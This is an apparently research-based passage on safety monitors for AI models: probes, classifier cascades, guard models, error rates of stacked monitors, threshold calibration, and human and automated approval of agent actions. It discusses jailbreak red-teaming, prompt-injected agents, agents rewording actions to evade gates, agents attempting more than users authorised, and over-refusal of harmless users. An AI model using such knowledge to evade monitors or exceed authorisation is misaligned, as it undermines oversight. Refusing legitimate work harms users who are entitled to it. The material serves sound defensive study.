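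A probe's weights record which combination of activations tended to accompany the label "harmful" in training, but not what the model was computing or what it will do next. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides an example. Three models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data, but only 43.9 per cent in languages with little. Yet a combination of activations learned from the well-covered languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the languages with little data. A probe could have flagged these requests as harmful, but its score would not have predicted whether the model would refuse them.

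### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's newer system combines a probe with a separate classifier. An exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it was designed to guard, passes through these steps:

1. A linear probe scores the exchange while the model writes its answer.
2. If the score stays below a first threshold, the answer continues. This is the case for about 94.5 per cent of traffic.
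3. Otherwise, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores the request and the answer together.
4. The system combines the two results, using each one's value of *z* from before the logistic function: *z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).
5. If the combined result exceeds a second threshold, the system blocks the answer.

The original system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. But an answer is easier to judge alongside the request, because "heat it gently for an hour" is harmless advice about soup but dangerous advice about a nerve agent. Cunningham and colleagues call a classifier that checks the two together an exchange classifier. Their first version needed 50 per cent more computing power than the original system because it used a larger model to check the answers.

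Escalation reduces that cost. An earlier study of cheaper classifiers, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the cost per exchange of such a two-stage system, or cascade, as

> *C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Anthropic first tried a small language model as the first stage. It cost a third as much as the second stage and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second stage on everything. A probe costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5 per cent, which brings the total down to about 0.055, an eighth as much.

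The combination in step 4 helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. If the probe gives *z* = 2 and the classifier gives *z* = −3, the combined value is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, a score of about 0.44, so the classifier's result slightly outweighs the probe's.

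The classifier cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe never escalates. But the probe's threshold can be low, because escalation alone doesn't interrupt anyone. In the earlier study, some cascades slightly outperformed their stronger stage alone, because the first stage screened out some of the stronger stage's false alarms. According to the study, however, this advantage on a fixed test might not survive attackers who target the first stage.

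### What a flag rate of 0.05 per cent means

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic in shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues had reported for the earlier system. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier system flagged only 0.073 per cent in a side-by-side comparison, so much of the apparent improvement probably comes from differences in set-up. The exchange classifier alone flagged 0.038 per cent, less than the final system.

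A low flag rate is good evidence that the system will rarely interrupt harmless conversations. Even if all 500 flags were mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.05 per cent. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the figure as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all flagged queries, some of which may have been harmful. The flag rate also doesn't measure the miss rate, since a classifier that flagged nothing would have a flag rate of zero.

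The evidence on misses comes from red-teaming. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack did so for all eight. The earlier system had 13 such partial successes in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. But the new system's rate is based on only one success. If both systems had been equally easy to defeat and every attempt independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still have occurred about 15 per cent of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also defeated an intermediate version on the full range of questions, with considerable effort and automated tools.

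The saving in computation is better established. The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier that checked all traffic. That classifier used more than the original system, compared with which the saving is about 29-fold. Part of the saving comes from a more efficient second-stage classifier, which alone cut computation by a factor of three. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computation to run.

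These figures exclude traffic that the classifiers don't check. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

### Probes at other developers

Google DeepMind also uses probes to protect its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares a simple linear probe with the probe they selected for further work and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to judge the same requests.

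| Type of input | Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long inputs | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
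| Attack requests rewritten by another model | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole input, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changes the result. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest value. This largely solved the problem with long inputs, but the probe still missed many attacks of other kinds, partly because the researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

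The cascade uses two thresholds for the probe score. It accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one and sends the rest to a language model. It made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error rates were highly uncertain. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed.

For its Beam model, Reflection AI, another developer, built a probe that also keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided recorded agent sessions into short passages and had a language model label each one. With a threshold set to flag at most 5 per cent of a difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages. A monitor using the language model Kimi K3, which read only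 the text, caught 72.7 per cent. The same labelling procedure produced the training and test data, which may have favoured the probe. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6 per cent.

Operators also have to decide whether the model should wait for the probe. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, supports both options. An inline probe can stop an answer before the next token. Other probes run separately and lose data if they fall behind, instead of slowing the model down, so they can miss part of a conversation when the system is busy.

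### Open guard models

Customers without access to a model's activations can still run a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests or answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents one that anyone can download. It is small, with 0.8 billion parameters, and scores every token of an answer.

The guard's first version had learned a shortcut. It could do well on its training data by judging the request and ignoring the answer, because 98 per cent of the harmful answers there were harmful from the first token. When the researchers tested it on pairs of answers to the same request, one harmless and one harmful, it classified both correctly in only 13.9 per cent of pairs. They then trained it on 106,043 more answers, pairing each harmless answer with a harmful one to the same request. About half of the harmful answers began harmlessly.

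After this and some further adjustment, false alarms on six public benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912, and the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The new average matched that of the best guards in the comparison, which are five to ten times larger. But the researchers used the guard's errors on these same benchmarks to decide what new examples to write, so the guard may do less well on unfamiliar data.

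The results also varied greatly between benchmarks, even at the same thresholds. On WildGuardTest, HaloGuard missed 30.1 per cent of harmful answers and flagged 4.9 per cent of harmless ones. On Aegis 2.0, it missed 7.9 per cent and flagged 27.0 per cent. These false-alarm rates are far higher than Anthropic's 0.05 per cent, but the comparison is unfair to HaloGuard because benchmarks contain many borderline cases that are rare in ordinary traffic, and because HaloGuard covers 29 kinds of harm while Anthropic's classifiers focus on a few weapons.

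### Disputed categories, new topics and other languages

Some of a classifier's apparent errors are disagreements about policy. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors that an intermediate version of their guard made on benchmarks. About two thirds were genuine mistakes. The benchmark's label was wrong in 19.4 per cent of cases, and the benchmark applied a different policy in 18.1 per cent (some cases had two causes). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also identifies conflicting policies as a problem for training and testing.

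One solution is to let each operator write the policy. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a guard that takes a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to check, then returns a score for "yes". They tested it on categories with different names and boundaries from those in its training data. A version trained only on public data caught 46.0 per cent of violations. Adding 4.4 million synthetic examples that contrast similar categories raised this to 95.0 per cent, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 90.8 to 75.9 per cent. The final version balanced the two measures better, with an F1 score of 91.3. However, ten of the twelve broad groups in the test had a rough counterpart in training, so the result is better evidence that the guard can handle redrawn boundaries than that it can catch unanticipated dangers.

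Guard models that perform well in one language may not perform well in another. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models detect conversations that break a written policy, in English and in ten African languages. The F1 score of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B was 97.3 in English. It fell to 84.9 when the conversations were in African languages, and to 78.3 when the policies were too. The score of a larger version fell from 95.1 to 52.0. The test used machine translation. The researchers removed poor translations, but some of the drop may come from those that remained.

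Training data has a similar weakness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that guards advertised as covering 17 or 119 languages rely heavily on machine-translated English examples. In *AfriGuard* (2026), even classifiers trained for African languages did better in English. For probes, part of the remedy may require little new data. Aziz and colleagues reused what their classifier had learned from well-covered languages and reset only the threshold, using a few examples from each new language.

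### Harmless users who are refused

False alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Google's selected probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. A monitor with a low average false-alarm rate can therefore still cause serious problems for a biologist or a security engineer.

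In August 2026 Anthropic changed its Claude Fable 5 model to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If the new classifiers still catch every harmful request that the old ones caught, at least that share of the earlier blocks were on harmless requests. Anthropic still bars some work in fields such as virology and toxicology because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. A more accurate classifier would not help a virologist with harmless intentions, because the policy itself forbids the request.

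## How monitor errors add up over actions and layers

An operator can raise a monitor's threshold to refuse fewer harmless requests, but the monitor will then miss more of the harmful ones. Each threshold gives two error rates, and rates that look good for a single action can look much worse over a million actions or when an agent keeps trying.

### The best available trade-off

Suppose the judge that checks the email assistant's messages for personal data gives only three scores. In this invented example, the ratio is the share of harmful emails with a given score divided by the share of harmless ones:

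| Score | Share of harmful emails | Share of harmless emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Medium | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.1 |

If the gate blocks only actions with high scores, its miss rate is 40 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. If it also blocks those with medium scores, both rates are 10 per cent. If it blocks all the high-scoring actions and a random half of the medium-scoring ones, the miss rate is 25 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5.5 per cent. On a graph, these pairs of rates lie on a ROC curve.

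A theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 shows that blocking the scores with the highest ratios first gives the best possible curve. Blocking only high scores catches 60 per cent of the harmful emails and stops 1 per cent of the harmless ones, whereas blocking only medium scores catches 30 per cent of the harmful emails and stops 9 per cent of the harmless ones.

Ray applies the theorem to gates. For any miss rate, there is a lowest false-alarm rate that no rule using the same information can beat, even one that combines several other rules. If higher scores always have higher ratios, as in the table, a simple threshold on the score reaches this limit. Processing the score further can't help, so an operator who finds both error rates too high needs a better judge or more information. The theorem covers a single decision and assumes that the gate does not affect which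 actions the agent proposes.

More information helps only if the judge can use it. Ray took 123 tool calls from the AgentDojo benchmark and presented each one twice in identical words, once with the instruction behind it coming from the user and once with it coming from a tool's output, which gave the agent no authority to act. A judge given only the call could do no better than guess. When the judges were also given the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 of the 123 pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same score in 108.

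Test reports often reduce the curve to one number, the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Three of the 23 judges in Ray's main comparison had almost the same AUC, about 0.81, but their curves differed visibly at low false-alarm rates, where most operators need a monitor to work. A specific target is more useful than the AUC, such as a miss rate of at most 5 per cent at a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent.

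### When harm is rare

Neither error rate depends on how common harm is, but the meaning of a flag does. Suppose a service handles a million actions, ten of which are harmful, and its monitor has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. The monitor catches nine of the ten. It also flags 0.5 per cent of the other 999,990 actions, or about 5,000, so roughly one flag in 560 is real. If a share *π* of all actions is harmful, *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

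> share of flags that are real = *π*(1 − *m*) / [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*]

A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would improve this only slightly, to about one in 500. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. By the rule of three, an operator would need to test more than 330,000 harmless actions without a flag to establish a rate that low.

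The problem does not show up in most test sets because they contain so many harmful cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for failed agent runs. On a test set in which 87 per cent of runs had failed, between 97 and 99 per cent of its flags were correct. At one setting, the detector catches 63 per cent of failures with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. At those rates, only a quarter of its flags would be correct in a service where 5 per cent of runs fail, and only 6 per cent would be correct where 1 per cent fail. The paper recommends choosing the threshold based on the number of alerts staff can handle.

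Detectors of hijacked agents have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80 per cent of attacks, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if 2 per cent of runs were attacks. If one run in a thousand were an attack, only one alert in 250 would be true. The share of true alerts also depended on the kind of harmless runs. At the 2 per cent attack rate, it was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless runs were ordinary ones, but 3.9 per cent when all of them were difficult cases.

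The effect of 5,000 false alarms depends on what the service does with flagged actions. If it sends them to a slower and more accurate check, the false alarms add some computation and a short delay. If it blocks them, it stops 5,000 legitimate actions to stop nine harmful ones.

### When an agent keeps trying

Suppose a gate misses only 1 per cent of harmful actions, but an agent makes 100 harmful attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

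> 1 − (1 − *m*)^*H* = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

where *m* is the miss rate and *H* the number of attempts. Ray also gives a version for an agent whose actions are only sometimes harmful. If each action is harmful with probability *q*, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − *qm*)^*H*. With one action in ten harmful, it falls to about 9.5 per cent over 100 actions.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a judge always gives the same email the same score, an agent gains nothing by sending that email 100 times, and the chance stays at 1 per cent. An agent that rewords the email after each refusal gets much closer to 100 separate chances. Without assuming independence, the risk can be as high as *H* × *m*, which is 100 per cent here.

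The formula also applies only if the agent may continue after every block. If the operator stops it at the first block, a harmful action gets through only if the gate misses the first attempt, which has a 1 per cent chance. But false alarms accumulate too. At a rate of 0.5 per cent per action, they would stop about 39 per cent of harmless 100-action tasks.

A limit of three blocks works much better in this example. An agent that makes only harmful attempts has about a 3 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³) of getting one through before the third block, and only about 1.4 per cent of harmless tasks would reach three false alarms. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as security research, so some users would reach the limit far more often.

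### Monitors that miss the same cases

Operators often put a second monitor behind the first, so that a harmful action has to get past both. If each misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. Without independence, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0, if each catches everything the other misses, to 10 per cent, if they miss exactly the same actions and the second monitor adds nothing.

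Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that connects the two error rates with the correlation *ρ* between the errors:

> joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent, the probability that both miss is 1 per cent plus *ρ* times 9 per cent, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 per cent, nearly four times the rate for independent monitors.

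A second monitor also produces its own false alarms. If either monitor can block an action and each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, together they block between 0.5 and 1 per cent of harmless actions. An operator who blocks only when both monitors flag an action gets fewer false alarms, but a harmful action then has to get past only one monitor. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, the pair misses between 10 and 20 per cent under this rule.

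Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. Two judges built on Claude models each missed 10.5 per cent. Together they missed 5.2 per cent, almost five times the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Combining one of these judges with 174 rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, but the judge and the rules together missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected from independent errors.

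Yang converts these results into the number of independent monitors that would do equally well. For two monitors with the same miss rate, this number is the logarithm of their joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of their individual miss rate. For the two Claude judges, it is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Together, all four judges in the main comparison were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Using models from different companies barely helped. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.38 independent judges.

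The good result for rules is tentative because it rests on seven joint misses, and Yang points out that failing to detect a correlation does not establish independence. The rules also missed 52.9 per cent of harmful actions in a set they were not written for, covering cloud services and related systems. Even if fully independent, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, every layer missed most cases, and the misses of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between full overlap and independence.

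A monitor's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it will add to other monitors. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the extra rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had jointly missed. A miss rate also depends on how referrals are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person instead of allowing or blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they did not, so the lower figure is right only where somebody deals with the referrals.

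Judges may share errors because some cases are hard for all of them. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the method.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether activation probes on different models share fewer errors than the models' written answers. They used 15 openly available models, with up to 405 billion parameters, to judge whether fixed claims were true. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims in their written answers, and 9.1 per cent when probes were used. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, since the correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers. These results are for pairs of probes, so they don't contradict Anthropic's finding that a probe and a separate classifier complement each other.

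With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. For an operator choosing a second monitor, its accuracy mattered at least as much as whether it came from a different model family.

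Measuring such overlap normally requires correct labels, which are scarce once a system is in use. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this need by using pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are consistent answers.

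Larger panels of judges run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, each of which 100 people had already answered. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

> *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one question in the whole set. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. People often disagree about questions of this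 kind, so the judges' errors might overlap less on clear-cut violations.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel beat every individual judge. Better models may not make the votes more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

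### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator usually has only a limited number of known violations to set a threshold with, and the miss rate in use may be higher than the rate in that sample. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold that allows for this. Ray's version has four steps:

1. Collect *n* known violations and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate for a single action, *τ*.
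3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)*τ* and round it down to a whole number.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*th lowest score. If *k* is 0, block everything.

With 99 known violations and a target of 5 per cent, *k* is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. Suppose the agent proposes a new violation from the same mix of cases as the other 99. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses the violation only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a 5 per cent chance. Ties between scores can only make a miss less likely. The argument works for any judge, but a poor judge will get a very low threshold and raise many false alarms.

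*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, uses an equivalent rule that explains the extra 1 in *n* + 1. It counts the future case as a miss in advance, and requires that

> (misses in the sample + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *τ*

In the example, four of the 99 known violations score below the threshold. Adding the future case gives 5 out of 100.

The target for each action becomes much stricter when an agent takes many actions. Suppose the operator wants at most a 5 per cent chance of missing any violation over 20 actions. The chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each action, so Ray divides the 5 per cent by 20, which gives a limit of 0.25 per cent per action. For *k* to reach 1, (*n* + 1) × 0.0025 must be at least 1, so the operator needs at least 399 known violations. With fewer, *k* rounds down to 0 and the gate blocks everything.

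A small sample of known violations limits how low a miss rate an operator can guarantee. Suppose an operator has 35 known violations and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. A new violation still has a 1 in 36 chance of scoring lower than all of them and being missed. No threshold based on those 35 scores can guarantee a miss rate below about 2.8 per cent unless the gate blocks everything.

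Ray hit this limit with 23 judges and 132 items from AgentDojo, of which 35 were violations. Each calibration used half of the items, including 17 or 18 violations, but a 5 per cent target needs at least 19 even for a single action. All 23 gates therefore blocked everything. With a 10 per cent target, a gate based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless items. The judges saw only short instructions, without the agent's earlier steps or any tool results, so these false-alarm rates may not apply to a gate that has this context.

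The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples the operator might have collected. With 399 violations and the threshold set at the lowest of their scores, the true miss rate would exceed 0.25 per cent for about 37 per cent of such samples. An operator who wants to be 95 per cent sure of staying below that rate needs about 1,200 violations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) takes a similarly strict approach to false alarms from activation probes, and sets no threshold where there are too few data to support one.

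Operators can calibrate the false-alarm rate more easily than the miss rate, since they have far more harmless examples than harmful ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026) does this for gates and recommends at least 1,000 legitimate examples for a target of 1 per cent. With 100, the average rate met the target, but individual samples could exceed it. Controlling the false-alarm rate does not control the miss rate, however. GPT-4o caught 88.7 per cent of harmful cases before the researchers calibrated it to the 1 per cent target, and 56.4 per cent afterwards. They said they would not use it for such a gate.

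All these guarantees hold only if future cases resemble the sample. Calibration on ordinary data does not extend to an adversary, who can look for violations that score lower than the known ones.

An operator who can calibrate on whole runs does not have to divide the target by the number of actions. Ray's method then counts a run as a failure if any violation in it scores below the threshold, and a 5 per cent target needs only 19 runs. But the recorded runs have to resemble future runs from beginning to end, which is hard to arrange because the gate changes how a run continues.

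### What an agent does after a block

Ray tested this by running an agent with and without a gate. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, worked on AgentDojo tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and general office work. The material it read contained hidden instructions meant to hijack it. Each condition had 949 runs. One gate used a judge with 3 billion parameters and a threshold of 0.5, and the other a judge with 7 billion parameters and a threshold of 0.7.

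| | No gate | 7-billion judge | 3-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking most of the agent's calls. If a gate had blocked the same share of calls at random in each kind of task, and each attack had needed only one call, about 14 of the 45 attacks would still have succeeded. The stricter gate did better than that, but much of its protection came from how much it blocked. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85 per cent of calls, and task completion fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

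The lighter gate's effect on attacks could have been chance. Ray also tried Gemma-2-9B on the banking and Slack tasks at three thresholds, and none significantly reduced successful attacks. The model had a reasonable AUC of 0.813 on a fixed test set, but it did not make a useful gate.

Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. Ray repeated 389 runs, matching each gated run with an ungated run on the same task and attack. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes later behaviour. But the model's outputs varied somewhat even when the set-up stayed the same, so a few of these cases may be due to chance.

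A block stops one call, but the agent continues and chooses its next step based on a conversation that now includes a refusal. An assistant that cannot look up a meeting in the calendar might instead open a document, which might contain hidden instructions. The assistant might also repeat the blocked call or give up on the task.

Logs from an agent that ran without a gate cannot be used to predict what the agent will do after a gate blocks an action. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically and receive identical scores as long as nothing blocks them. After a block, one stops safely while the other may propose a new violation. Because their logs without a gate are the same, an operator cannot determine from them how much a gate would have to block to keep the system safe.

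In experiments with other gates, the outcome depended heavily on what the gate blocked. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), agents went on to do what the user had authorised after 12 of 13 blocks on unauthorised actions. They failed to do so after each of the nine blocks on authorised actions. These numbers are very small, but *TACT-Bench* (2026) found something similar in 1,242 harmless runs with the Policy-Guard defence. Of the 374 calls it blocked, 322 were legitimate. It later allowed 175 of these, once the agent had completed a required step such as getting the user's confirmation. It never allowed the other 147, which occurred in 101 runs, and 100 of those runs failed.

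Telling an agent why its call was blocked can help it recover. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against formal rules, one small model kept repeating refused calls, so its 271 blocked calls covered only 141 different actions. When the system explained what was missing, blocked calls across all five models fell from 983 to 719, but the share of refused actions that the agents later completed properly rose only from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent.

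Operators can find out how an agent responds to blocks without testing every gate from scratch. *agent-risk* (2026) describes a method that saves a copy of the agent's environment before each high-scoring step, then restarts the agent from the copies where a given gate would have blocked it to observe what it does after the refusal. Using 7,200 runs recorded without a gate, the researchers predicted how often harm would occur with each of two gates, to within 1.5 percentage points of the rate in live tests. The restarts needed 15 per cent as many agent calls as testing both gates live. When the researchers instead assumed that a blocked agent stops, their estimate for one gate met their safety limit, but the gate did not meet it in live tests.

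## People and automated reviewers approving an agent's actions

A gate can also rely on a person's decision. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, the software around it pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse the action. Users are well placed to judge because they know better than any program what they wanted, but many stop reading the prompts.

### Why approval prompts wear out

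Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode it asks before most of these actions, which can mean hundreds of prompts a day. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the figure suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts.

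Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

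Approval prompts can also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the agent could act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the user a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the script will do.

### How an automated reviewer decides

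In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. A second language model, the reviewer, now makes most of the decisions that users used to make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, describe the path of a tool call:

1. The software applies any fixed rules that the user or their organisation has written. It suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code to run.
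2. It lets most read-only actions through without review, along with most edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually undo.
3. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If that answer is to block, the reviewer examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
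5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again.

The second check exists to reduce false alarms. In March 2026 Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of them, and both checks together would have blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second check also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent, while trying to help, attempted more than the user had authorised. The first check alone missed 6.6 per cent of these, and the two together missed 17 per cent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the full system could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

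The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tool results, which could include hidden instructions from a web page or file. A separate probe scans the tool results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The reviewer did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

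Under this restriction, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts from trusted software, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether a code repository is public.

Users can lift many blocks by explicitly approving the specific action. For example, a user who wants to let the agent force-push (overwrite a project's shared history) also has to name the branch. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to send such data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

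### People and the reviewer on the same commands

Anthropic compared the automated reviewer with people in an experiment it published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

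The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

Using the testers as a second check would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, raising the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5 per cent of these commands, well below their overall rate, which suggests that some of the commands were hard for people as well.

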